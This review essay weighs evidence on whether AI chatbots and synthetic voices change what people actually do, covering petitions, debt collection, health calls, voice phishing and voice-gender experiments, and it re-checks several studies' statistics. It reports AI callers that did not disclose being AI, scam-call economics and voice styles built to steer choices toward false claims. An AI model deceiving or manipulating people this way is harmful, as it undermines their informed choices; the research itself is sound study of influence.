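In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, an AI used text conversations to try to persuade people to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted people as having signed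 only if they completed all these steps.

| Action | Experiment | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 1 | +12.8 percentage points |
| Signed the petition | 2 | +19.7 percentage points |
| Kept a donation with the organisation when offered another charity | 1 | +11.3 percentage points |
| Chose the organisation over another charity | 2 | +6.1 percentage points |
| Gave part of a bonus to the organisation | 1 | +£0.08 |
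| Clicked up to 100 times to raise money for it | 1 | +2.3 clicks |

All six effects were statistically significant, but the one on clicking depended on the child poverty petition and lost its significance without it.

Attitudes moved much less than signing did. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't be larger than 0.5, so a rise of 19.7 percentage points in signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations, more than twice the rise in support. Measuring only opinions would have seriously underestimated the conversations' effect.

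The researchers then asked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, combining five models with three types of conversation, and the second had eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

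Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by distinguishing persuading from mobilising. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, because they had something to learn and their views had room to change. Signatures came mostly from people who already agreed but had never acted on their views, and who needed a reason to open the website now rather than more facts about nuclear weapons.

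The lack of correlation between changes in opinion and signatures is less certain than the effects themselves. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight conditions the range is wider. The strategies also won similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect. And because the correlations compare conditions rather than people, they don't show that a person's opinions are unrelated to their actions. The direct comparison of instructions is better evidence, since facts clearly helped change opinions in both experiments but didn't help win signatures in either.

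This finding weakens the evidence each side favours. As sceptics say, an agent that moves opinions by 10 points in an experiment may produce no corresponding change in behaviour. But a chatbot with a near-zero effect on opinions of UBI could still affect what people do. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each person's view. It would probably have had more success getting supporters of UBI to sign something, but the study's three questions could not have detected that.

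The sceptics' main point still stands, though. People in the petition experiments were being paid to talk with the AI, and the website was one click away. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion may be getting people to engage at all, rather than choosing the right technique. Signing a petition also takes little effort compared with changing one's diet or getting vaccinated.

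### AI and human debt collectors

Some of the best evidence on AI phone calls comes from debt collection, where doing what the caller asks costs people money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese company that lends to online shoppers. When borrowers missed a payment, either a human or an AI phoned them, gave them information about the debt, warned them of the consequences of not paying and tried to get a promise to pay. The researchers measured the value of the repayments, adjusted for delay, as a share of the overdue amount.

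The company permanently assigned AI to nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay. Humans took over larger debts by the sixth day at the latest. Borrowers just below and just above the 300 yuan limit should be otherwise alike, so a jump in repayment at that limit shows the effect of the callers. Repayment was 9 percentage points lower with AI after a month and about 5 points lower after a year. The gap was largest among borrowers with poor credit scores. Reliable borrowers may have needed only a reminder, which the AI could give nearly as well as a person.

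The company ran a randomised experiment on some larger debts. Humans made all the calls to half of the borrowers. The AI called the other half for the first four days of calling, and humans called them after that. At the end of those four days, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less. The gap fell to about 2 points five days after humans took over and to 0.8 points by day 30, then barely narrowed over the following 11 months. Borrowers who had started with the AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

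Differences appeared in the first conversation. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, so it did get their attention. But the AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter on average, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers who promised the AI they would pay were also less likely to do so.

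Choi and colleagues suggest that people don't feel bound by a promise to a machine, or are less ashamed to break one. This fits the view that speech persuades by making an agent seem human, because borrowers could easily recognise the AI's synthetic voice as artificial. The lasting damage to repayments fits too, because when borrowers first heard from an inexperienced human, or on a weekend, repayments also started lower but recovered within days.

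But the words differed too. The AI followed a script and sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories, and about a fifth of its calls ran into a long silence. A 2021 upgrade, one of a series that mainly improved how well it understood speech, raised early repayments by 3 percentage points. An AI with the same voice but better conversational ability might therefore have closed some of the gap. The calls date from 2021 to 2023, before phone agents that could improvise replies were common. Newer agents cope with longer and less predictable calls. In a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, job applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer, though those agents were meant to collect information, not to persuade.

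What the AI asked for also matters. *Selling in the Wild* notes an earlier field experiment in which AI callers that did not disclose that they were AI sold loan renewals as well as proficient human workers did. Borrowers may have wanted the renewal, while few people want to hand over money.

The debt study supports sceptics less than it first seems to. Every borrower got calls from either a person or the AI, so the study shows that this AI was less effective than a person, not that it had no effect. It also shows that a single phone conversation can matter a good deal in ordinary life. Borrowers were paying with their own money, and whether a human or an AI called changed the share who paid the same day by 18 percentage points.

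### Health and fundraising calls

An AI agent with a health message has an easier task in one respect, because it asks people to do something for their own good. *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities* describes calls from an agent named Ana to 1,878 US patients who were due for bowel cancer screening. The patients had no active online account with their health system, and emails were unlikely to reach them. Ana explained the screening, answered questions and offered to send a home test. Among Spanish speakers, 18.2% asked for the test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. But the study had no control group, so it can't show how many would have asked for a test without the call, and some of those who asked may never have used it.

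Randomised trials of AI health calls exist, but they don't necessarily test persuasion. Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (*Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, 2025) studied whether such calls were a feasible way to support people with an irregular heartbeat after they left hospital.

The best randomised evidence on whether a conversational agent can change a costly health decision comes from a text chatbot. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, researchers in China randomly assigned 180 school classes, with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15. Half of the classes got access to an LLM chatbot about the HPV vaccine for two weeks, and the rest got usual care. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the usual-care group. Most families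 in China pay for this vaccine themselves.

That difference of 5.3 percentage points, in something that takes money and effort, is hard to reconcile with the claim that influence disappears outside the laboratory. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of two weeks of reminders that the vaccine exists. It also provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could push parents towards something they had reason to refuse.

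A voice isn't always an advantage in this setting. EMJ's *Text Messages Boost Colon Cancer Screening Uptake* reports a trial at eight health centres in New York. Within 21 days, 58.9% of patients who received three automated text messages had completed a bowel cancer test, compared with 49.8% of those who received one call from a nurse. The texts may have done better only because there were three of them. Still, the nurses were human, so even a perfectly humanlike agent would not necessarily have done better than the texts.

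There seems to be no comparable trial of fundraising calls by AI. The nearest evidence comes from human callers. *Do Thank-You Calls Increase Charitable Giving?* reports experiments with 500,000 new donors to public television stations and a national charity, some of whom got a thank-you call. Fundraising professionals predicted that the calls would increase the share who gave again by 80%, but the calls made no difference. They did not ask for money, so an appeal by phone could still work, but the result is a reason to doubt the industry's confidence in personal contact. A team at the University of Bern has registered an online experiment, *Donations in the digital age*, on how people give when they deal with a machine instead of a human. It is due to run until February 2027.

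### Scam calls

In voice phishing, a caller pretends to be someone else to get money or private information. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults about scam calls made with AI voices and, for comparison, human voices in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. Across five categories of scam, the overall compliance rate was 16.5%. In the worst category, in which the caller claims that a relative is in trouble, up to 36% of people would or might have complied. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, and the best AI voices scored about as well as the human ones.

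Survey participants heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call and said what they would do, so the figures measure stated intention. They could be too high, because in real life many people ignore unknown numbers, and those who answer can hang up and ring the relative. They could also be too low, because a person sitting calmly at a computer may not realise how they would react if they believed their daughter had just been arrested. The 36% figure includes everyone who said only that they might comply, and neither percentage is an estimate of how many calls would succeed.

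Heiding and colleagues attribute the main present danger of AI scam calls to their low cost rather than to unusual persuasiveness. They estimate that a scam using human callers on US wages loses money, while one using AI callers could make a profit with several of the models they tested. This weakens the argument that attention is the main limit on influence. A campaign that pays to reach each voter needs a good share of them to listen, but a fraudster whose calls cost almost nothing can continue even if almost every call fails.

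## Whether pace, pitch and voice quality alone can change a choice

When calls cost almost nothing, a voice that persuades even one more person in a thousand is worth using, and a developer can change the voice without changing the script. Few experiments keep the words the same, change only a synthetic voice and record what people choose. In most of those, people had nothing to lose by their choice.

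### Meals read by an older and a newer voice

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, asked 101 people online which meal in each of four pairs they found more appealing. One pair was grilled chicken with roasted vegetables versus grilled cod with steamed asparagus. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, and the researchers matched the meals in each pair for diet and healthiness. For 73 participants, an older synthetic voice read one meal and a newer voice read the other. The researchers varied which meal got which voice, so the food should not explain a preference for one voice. The other 28 heard the older voice read everything.

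The older voice was Amazon's Joey, which joins fragments of recorded speech. The newer ones, Les and William, came from a neural network that generates the sound from scratch. Another 50 people rated all three voices on scales from 5 to 25.

| | Joey (older) | Les (newer) | William (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, words per minute | 100 | 150 | 180 |
| Average pitch, Hz | 93 | 122 | 133 |
| Pitch variation (standard deviation), Hz | 13 | 34 | 33 |
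| Easy to understand, 5–25 | 15.7 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| Enjoyable to listen to, 5–25 | 11.4 | 16.6 | 17.0 |
| Suited to suggesting food, 5–25 | 12.5 | 17.4 | 18.0 |

People chose the newer voices' meals more often (p = 0.033), with no significant difference between Les and William. The researchers call the effect small to medium, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

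The p-value is probably too low, because the test seems to count everyone twice. It has 146 observations, but only 73 people heard two voices, which matches the paper's other tables. A similar test on the whole sample has 202 observations for 101 people. The researchers apparently recorded how many of the four meals each person took from the newer voice, then recorded how many they took from the older one as a separate observation. Someone who picks the newer voice three times must pick the older voice once, so the second count adds no information.

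The effect of this on the result can be worked out. Write n₀ for the number of people who never chose the newer voice's meal, n₁ for those who chose it once, and so on up to n₄. With everyone counted twice, the test statistic is

χ² = 2 × [(n₄ − n₀)² / (n₄ + n₀) + (n₃ − n₁)² / (n₃ + n₁)] = 10.515.

The factor of 2 at the front comes from the double counting. Without it, the statistic is 5.26. It rests on two comparisons (all four meals against none, and three against one), so the p-value is e^(−5.26/2), or about 0.07, which is no longer statistically significant. Cramér's V stays at 0.27 because the correction halves both the statistic and the number of observations.

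The preference could still be real. If people's choices otherwise varied like coin tosses, these figures would mean they chose the newer voice's meal at most 57% of the time, instead of 50%. A test of that average alone could give a p-value as low as 0.02. The experiment is a reasonable hint that a voice can tip a choice between two similar meals, but it needs to be repeated on a larger scale.

Even if the effect is real, nobody can tell which feature of the voice caused it. William spoke almost twice as fast as Joey, reading a ten-word meal in a little over three seconds where Joey took six. He also spoke about six semitones higher and with much more variation in pitch, and the three voices sounded like different men. Listeners also found Joey harder to understand, so some may have picked a meal because they had heard it properly. Dubiel and colleagues think this unlikely for a voice that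 companies have used for years, and participants could replay the recordings. But listeners may have caught every word and still found Joey harder to follow.

The result counts against the simple rule that a lower voice is more persuasive. A lower pitch sounded more confident in several of the human-speaker experiments, yet the lowest voice lost here. Trust may not explain the result either, since an earlier experiment that Dubiel and colleagues cite found a standard synthetic voice more trustworthy than a neural one. The simplest explanation is that people tended to favour the more pleasant voice. Hearing the two side by side probably made Joey sound worse than it would have alone. People using a phone agent wouldn't normally hear that contrast, because the agent reads out every plan in the same voice.

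Afterwards, participants rated how much seven factors had influenced their choices. Among people who heard two voices, the way the assistant presented the options had the lowest average rating, 2.95 out of 5. This was significantly lower than the ratings for the ingredients, good experiences with similar dishes and familiarity with the food, but not significantly lower than those for health, novelty or an interesting combination of ingredients. The researchers conclude that people may underestimate the voice's influence. However, people who heard two voices gave presentation more weight than those who heard only Joey (p = 0.017), so some of them apparently noticed a difference in presentation. Ranking presentation last was also accurate if the voice changed at most about one choice in fifteen.

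### Permission requests in text and aloud

A voice assistant has to ask for permission before it can get someone's location or phone number, and platforms such as Alexa now let it ask out loud. Leschanowsky and colleagues tested these requests in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 343 people in the UK read about an imaginary app for booking rides, keeping fit or finding recipes. They then read or heard one request for their data and moved a slider to show how likely they were to accept it.

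The requests had three levels of intrusiveness. At the mildest level, the company would use the data only for the current service, share it with nobody and delete it straight afterwards. The middle level added special offers, sharing with other European companies and storage for six months. The most intrusive requests were for credit card details or medical history, which the company could use in any way it considered helpful and keep for ten years.

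Listeners were less willing than readers to accept the middle request (p = 0.042 after correction for testing three levels). Going by the published test statistic, a randomly chosen reader was more willing than a randomly chosen listener about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Listeners were also less willing to accept the mildest request, but that difference was no longer significant after the correction. There was no significant difference for the most intrusive request. The researchers suggest that people reacted so strongly to its content that it no longer mattered whether they heard or read it.

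It is less clear why a voice should make people more cautious. Participants did not find the spoken requests more intrusive, and clarity and comprehension did not differ significantly either. The researchers suggest that people were more cautious because spoken requests were new to them and made them feel less in control. In their comments, some listeners asked for a written version or a link, and one wrote that an AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all".

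This is only weak evidence against the view that speech persuades by making an agent seem human. Participants responded by moving a slider on a screen and never had to refuse the assistant aloud, so any reluctance to say no to a voice had little chance to show. The slider also measured stated intention rather than an actual decision.

### Speeding up one word

The second experiment recorded a decision, and the voice differed only in the speed of one word. The 594 participants, again from the UK, heard the fitness app's request at one of the three levels. The request ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept", and they clicked one of two buttons. A third of the groups heard this sentence at normal speed, another third heard the synthesiser say "Decline" 20% faster, and the rest heard it say "Accept" 20% faster.

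The researchers chose a 20% speed increase after two small listening tests. Slowing "Accept" made it sound less natural, while speeding up either word did not. A 10% increase was too subtle, because about four in ten listeners could not tell it from the normal version.

Since a slower word sounds emphasised, saying one option quickly should make the other stand out. A fast "Decline" should therefore raise acceptance, and a fast "Accept" should lower it. The table shows the share of people who accepted.

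| Version | Mild request | Middle request | Most intrusive request | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 87.3% | 39.7% | 25.0% | 50.7% |
| "Decline" 20% faster | 89.2% | 44.3% | 31.8% | 55.1% |
| "Accept" 20% faster | 93.8% | 55.8% | 23.3% | 57.6% |

Average acceptance was higher in the second and third rows than in the first, and highest in the third. If emphasis steered people, the second row would be above the first, but the third would be below it. The largest increase in the table, 16 points for the middle request, is also in the wrong direction. None of these differences was significant when the researchers tested each level separately. With an average of 66 people per cell, even a 16-point gap is within the margin of error.

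After seeing that both changes seemed to raise acceptance, Leschanowsky and colleagues merged the two groups and compared them with the normal version. The odds of accepting were about one and a half times as high in the merged group, with a p-value of 0.047. They had originally planned a different comparison. Merging groups because they moved in the same direction makes a significant result more likely even when the voice has no effect, and with a p-value this close to 0.05, even a small correction for this would make the result non-significant.

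They suggest that speaking two options in the same way prompts people to reflect, while speaking them differently lets people fall back on habit, which is often to accept. This is possible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and they advise caution themselves. A designer who wanted more people to decline could not use this finding, because neither change made people more likely to do so.

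The request itself mattered far more than its delivery. At normal speed, acceptance fell by 62 points between the mildest and the most intrusive request, whereas the changes in pace were associated with average differences of 4 and 7 points. Participants seemed to agree, rating the influence of the two words' pace on their decision at 3.16 out of 7. Those who had heard an altered word gave pace no more weight than the others did, and did not regret their choice more.

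### Authoritative and friendly voices in Mandarin

The largest effects come from one of the smallest experiments. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin on 36 people with an average age of 23. They used five styles (authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain), each at a normal and an exaggerated strength, plus a neutral voice that imitated ordinary Chinese assistants. Every participant did a shopping task and a question-answering task on a website.

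In one part of each task, participants chose between options, and a styled voice read the target, the option the researchers wanted them to pick. The target was a product in the shopping task and a false claim in the other task. The table shows how often participants chose the target.

| Task | Style | Neutral voice | Styled voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Authoritative, normal | 2.9% | 35.3% |
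| Shopping | Authoritative, exaggerated | 2.9% | 61.7% |
| Question-answering | Authoritative, normal | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Question-answering | Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Question-answering | Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |

The paper describes the second row as an increase of 2,027.6%, which is so large mainly because the baseline is so low. With so few participants, 2.9% is about one choice in 34. If one more person had picked the target with the neutral voice, the increase would have been about 950%. The three shopping percentages also add up to 100%, allowing for rounding, so they may be shares of a single set of choices rather than three separate success rates. In that case, the result should be compared with an equal share of one third, not with 2.9%.

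Even in percentage points, the effects look too large to expect elsewhere. In Van Zant and Berger's experiment with more than a thousand listeners, a persuasive human voice raised the share making a given choice by 5 points, while several of the effects here exceed 50. Part of the reason may be that the target option sounded different from everything around it, and each participant heard this contrast repeatedly. One participant first wondered if they had misheard, but by the second time was sure there were several voices. People who notice that one option has a different voice may take it as a hint about what the website or the researcher wants them to click.

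Zhang and colleagues also made small changes to the texts to suit the voices. They do not treat this as a flaw, since a voice that clashes with its words sounds odd. But some of the effect could come from the wording, so the experiment cannot show what the voice did alone.

The styles also changed many features at once. Compared with the neutral voice, the exaggerated authoritative voice was about 15% slower and two semitones lower in pitch. Its harmonics-to-noise ratio was also about 4 dB lower, which suggests a rougher sound. Some features did not change as planned. The researchers designed the urgent voice to be louder than normal, but its exaggerated version was more than 6 dB quieter than the neutral voice. Listeners in a separate test still recognised most of the styles, so a style can be recognisable without all of its intended features.

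Other parts of the experiment used seven-point ratings, and the effects there were smaller and more believable. A moderately emotional voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76, but exaggerating the emotion removed most of the gain. An urgent voice raised intention slightly at normal strength and lowered it when exaggerated. In the question-answering task, trust in the information fell from 4.91 to 4.42 with a friendly voice and from 4.78 to 3.85 with an urgent one. Participants said the friendly voice sounded too casual for the subject. A style that helps sell a product may therefore make a factual answer less credible.

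### Robots with Steve Jobs's delivery

The Danish study *Speech Melody Matters* (Fischer, Niebuhr and colleagues) adjusted one synthetic male voice to match measurements of Steve Jobs's or Mark Zuckerberg's delivery on stage. The Jobs version was higher, faster and louder than the Zuckerberg version. It also had a wider pitch range, more emphatic stress, shorter pauses and fewer hesitations. Neither version sounded like the man himself, because the underlying voice stayed the same.

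This comparison is better than the one between Joey and William because both versions use the same speaker. The researchers tested the two versions on three robots, each with a different goal.

| What counted as following the robot | People | Jobs version | Zuckerberg version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longer of two questionnaires | 209 | 79% | 72% |
| Choosing the sight it recommended in Paris | 15 | 59% | 41% |
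| Taking fruit instead of sweets after its health advice | 31 | 44% | 33% |

All three differences favour the Jobs version, but none is strong evidence. The paper reports only the second as significant, with p = 0.043, but the published t value of 2.11 for 15 people gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.053. In the third experiment, 7 of 16 people in the Jobs group took fruit, against 5 of 15 in the Zuckerberg group, so the difference would have disappeared if two more people in the Zuckerberg group had taken it. The robot also offered to measure people's blood pressure and praised taking the stairs, but everyone in both groups accepted the measurement and took the stairs, so neither result could show a difference between the groups.

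The researchers also pooled the first and third experiments and reported a significant result (one-sided p = 0.03). The published counts don't seem to support it. Combined, they give 74% for the Jobs version and 67% for the Zuckerberg version, and an ordinary two-sided test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.24.

The voices had much clearer effects on what people thought of the robots. In all three experiments, listeners found the Jobs version more enthusiastic, charming and passionate.

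Fischer and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which researchers changed only the pitch of a robot's speech to make it more expressive. Neither experiment found any effect on whether people followed the robot's advice, or said they would. In one, listeners barely noticed the difference in expressiveness, so the change may have been too weak. Fischer and colleagues prefer the explanation that persuasive speakers differ from others in a combination of features, of which pitch is not the most important. If they are right, testing one feature at a time could miss an effect that appears only when several change together.

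In a later study, *Computer-Generated Speaker Charisma and Its Effects on Human Actions*, Niebuhr and Michalsky (2019) asked 30 residents of the Danish town of Sønderborg to drive from the marina to the university campus. They wanted to test whether a charismatic computer voice could get the drivers to act against their better knowledge. The subtitle, "How Steve Jobs' Tone of Voice Can Take You Anywhere", shows that they concluded it could.

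The design has an advantage over asking people to choose meals on a screen. Local drivers know the way, so following a bad direction wastes their time, and they can ignore the voice whenever they like. They also have to decide quickly while doing something else, and under the elaboration likelihood model, a confident voice should work as a simple cue in those conditions. But someone on a test drive may follow odd directions to cooperate with the test. And even if the researchers split 30 drivers into just two equal groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the experiment could not measure a modest effect of tone.

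### What it would take to separate the features

Researchers have isolated only two of these features. Leschanowsky and colleagues changed the pace of a single word, and the two earlier robot experiments changed pitch. None of these studies found the expected effect. The positive results all come from experiments that changed several features at once, and sometimes the speaker or the wording as well. None of the experiments changed loudness or voice quality alone, or the overall pace of a voice without also changing its pitch.

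Features may persuade only in combination, as Fischer and colleagues believe. Or the voices may have persuaded people for a simpler reason, such as being easier to understand or standing out from the other options. The single-feature experiments may also have been too small, or their changes too slight, to show an effect.

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) compared pairs of synthetic clips. Listeners preferred to talk to agents that spoke faster, paused less between clauses, varied their pitch more and let it fall further at the end. These preferences fit the meal experiment, since Joey was slow and flat, and they suggest which features to test next. But the clips differed in many ways at once, and preferring to talk to an agent doesn't show that listeners would buy what it recommends.

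Researchers can now easily vary pitch, loudness and pace separately in synthetic speech. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) used a single synthetic voice and written instructions, such as to stay quiet and completely monotone, to create all eight combinations of lively or flat pitch, loud or soft speech, and fast or slow pace. Listeners judged the recordings for sarcasm, but the same method could produce recordings that recommend a subscription. It is important to check the output, because across all the candidate clips, the lively and flat versions differed by only about 5 Hz in pitch variation, much less than the clips within each version differed from one another.

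A decisive experiment could use the software company's phone agent. The agent would describe Basic and Pro to every caller in the same words and the same synthetic voice. For each of three features, such as pace, pitch variation and breathiness, it would pick at random whether to use the more attractive setting for Basic or for Pro, making eight versions of the call. If pace can steer people, more callers should choose Pro when Pro gets the more attractive pace than when Basic does, whatever the settings of the other two features.

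Another group would hear both plans read in the same plain way. Without this group, researchers could not tell whether a voice steered callers towards one plan or just made them more likely to buy something, a problem in the "Accept" and "Decline" experiment. Afterwards, callers would say what each plan cost and included, to show whether a voice had worked by making one plan easier to follow. They would also need to spend money they could otherwise keep.

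In this design, every caller hears some setting of all three features, so each feature splits the whole sample in half. The roughly 2,130 people needed to detect a 6-point effect of one feature are therefore enough to test all three, not counting the group that hears the plain version. Testing Fischer and colleagues' idea requires a larger sample. Researchers would need about 8,500 people, four times as many, to detect a 6-point difference in one feature's effect between the two settings of another.

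Having each person make several small choices would reduce these numbers, as long as the analysis counts each person once. The experiment should also use more than one voice. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge* recommends testing many voices from each speech system, because a result from a single voice may apply only to that voice.

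## Whether it matters who the agent sounds like

Most callers will hear the software company's phone agent as a man or a woman, young or middle-aged, and from a particular place. The developer chooses these traits, often from a menu. Even if pitch and pace have little effect by themselves, listeners may judge the same recommendation differently depending on who seems to be making it.

### What listeners expect from men and women

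Role congruity theory is one explanation of how this could happen. People have unspoken expectations about which roles and areas of expertise suit men or women, and they give less authority to a speaker who doesn't fit those expectations. Dolan (2026) explains in *Researchers used AI phone calls* that people tend to see education, health care and aid to the poor as feminine political issues, and crime, the economy and national defence as masculine ones.

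The theory matters for agents only if people apply the same expectations to software. *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) cites evidence that they do, and that an AI's apparent gender can affect willingness to donate. If so, the best voice should depend on the call. Callers who think of technology as a male field should find a male voice more convincing when the phone agent explains data security, while a female voice might do better when the agent reassures someone about a billing mistake.

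In a political argument, a voice could seem wrong for the topic or for the position it argues. Listeners who expect women to be compassionate may find it odd when a female voice argues for cutting aid to the poor, even though they think the topic suits a woman. The table shows which voice each version of the theory predicts will have the advantage.

| The agent argues for | Better voice if the topic matters | Better voice if the position matters |
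|---|---|---|
| More defence spending | Male | Male |
| Less defence spending | Male | Female |
| More aid to the poor | Female | Female |
| Less aid to the poor | Female | Male |

Under either version, each voice has the advantage in half of the rows. If a poor fit hurts both voices equally, an experiment could find no overall difference between them even if the theory is correct. An overall advantage for male voices would suggest that listeners see men as more authoritative on politics in general. *Persistence of voice-pitch bias against policy differences* gives some reason to expect such an advantage, because it reports that voters tend to prefer human candidates with lower voices when everything else is equal.

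### Political phone calls with male and female voices

These predictions are hard to test with human speakers, because even trained actors struggle to keep gendered habits of speech constant in live conversation. Ethan Busby and colleagues avoided this problem by using AI callers in an experiment published in *PNAS* in 2026. They recruited about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025 and measured their views on defence spending and aid to the poor. For each issue, participants said whether the spending does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it strengthens democracy.

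An AI caller then discussed defence with half of the participants and aid to the poor with the other half. The researchers randomly assigned male and female voices, keeping the groups balanced by participants' gender and party. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report on the paper, adds that the caller used 14 synthetic voices with various accents and that the calls lasted two to three minutes. GPT-4o wrote the replies and a synthesiser read them out. The agent asked what the participant thought and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Its instructions were the same for every voice.

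On average, the calls moved people towards the agent's position, and the effects of male and female voices did not differ significantly. With about 2,150 people per voice gender, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, so its null result is much more informative than those from experiments with a few dozen listeners.

People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the topic probably caused this difference. But they tested only one masculine and one feminine topic, so GPT-4o may have had better arguments about defence. Women changed their views more than men did, but this is only a correlation. For example, the women may have held weaker opinions on these two issues.

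Participants knew in advance that they would talk to an AI, although the agent did not say so during the call. People may apply gender expectations less strictly to a machine, so the result does not show that women who campaign by phone are as persuasive as men.

### A possible penalty for female voices

An earlier summary of the experiment, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but not for male voices that did so. Preece's conference abstract, *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, makes the same claim. This would support the version of the theory in which the position matters, but only for female voices.

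According to Век, female voices were slightly less persuasive in some situations when they argued for positions that people associate with men. This finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, which seems to support it only weakly, and it needs further testing.

Any penalty is also probably small, because a large one would likely have shown up in the overall comparison. If female voices lost some persuasiveness in half of their calls and male voices never did, the average for female voices would fall by half the penalty. The margin of error for the overall comparison is roughly 0.06 standard deviations. Assuming the measured difference was close to zero, the penalty could hardly be more than about 0.12 standard deviations, unless female voices gained persuasiveness in their other calls.

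The experiment was too small to confirm a penalty of that size. With participants divided by topic and position, each of the four comparisons had about 540 people per voice gender, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 standard deviations or more. Four separate tests also have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result when no difference exists (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). The penalty is worth testing in a new experiment, but the current evidence is too weak to justify giving a political phone agent a male voice.

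### Tone, age and gender in product recommendations

Shopping experiments have found larger differences between voices, but mostly in ratings. In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews with a voice assistant. Each person heard one type of synthetic voice read six short reviews of household products. After each review, they rated how likely they were to buy the product, and at the end they rated how compelling and convincing the voice was.

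The researchers made voices sound younger or older by changing their pitch and pace. They dropped the oldest voices because listeners could not recognise the intended age. Among the rest, people found the middle-aged female voice less persuasive than both the middle-aged male voice (by 0.40 standard deviations) and the younger female voice (by 0.38).

Pias and colleagues conclude that middle-aged male and younger female voices persuade best. But both significant differences involve the middle-aged female voice, so the clearest finding is that people rated that voice poorly. With about 84 people for each combination of age and gender, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. Smaller estimates would not have been significant, so the true differences are probably smaller than the published ones.

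Participants said how likely they were to buy the products but didn't buy any, although the paper says that the voices influenced "purchase decisions". The combination of the voice's age and gender had no significant direct effect on how likely people said they were to buy. The researchers found only an indirect effect, in which the type of voice predicted how persuasive it seemed, and that rating predicted purchase intention. But participants rated the products before they rated the voice, so some may have called the voice convincing because they had just said they would buy several products.

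Positive voices seemed much more persuasive than negative ones, but positive voices read only favourable reviews and negative voices read only critical ones, so the comparison can't separate tone from content. For favourable reviews, a cheerful voice was about as persuasive as a neutral one. For critical reviews, a sad or frustrated voice was less persuasive than a neutral one. Some participants liked enthusiasm, but one found it "suspicious that it's selling something". A developer who makes the phone agent sound thrilled about Pro may therefore not make it any more persuasive.

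A follow-up, *Building Trust Through Voice* (Pias, Freel and colleagues, 2024), analysed how attractive the same 335 people had found the voices and how much they trusted the assistant. Listeners found positive and neutral voices more attractive than negative ones, and they trusted an assistant more if they found its voice attractive. The voice's age and gender had no significant effect on trust. However, the published model lists age and gender separately, so it could have missed low trust in one combination, such as the middle-aged female voice. Because the participants were the same, the follow-up does not independently confirm the first paper.

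### Why a dominant voice may not change a decision

Pitch affects how dominant a synthetic voice sounds. In *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence*, Shiramizu, Lee and colleagues (2022) had about 500 people rate 46 synthetic voices on 17 traits. Most of the variation in ratings fell along two dimensions, valence (traits such as trustworthiness and competence) and dominance (which included aggressiveness). Lower voices sounded more dominant, and pitch accounted for 74% of the variation in dominance, but it was not significantly related to valence.

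The researchers then made a higher and a lower version of each voice, about four and a half semitones apart. All the voices read the same sentence about rainbows, and 160 new listeners rated them on seven-point scales.

| Trait | Listeners | Change in rating with the lower version | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 44 | +0.53 | Yes |
| Aggressiveness | 40 | +0.22 | Yes |
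| Trustworthiness | 40 | −0.20 | No |
| Competence | 36 | −0.07 | No |

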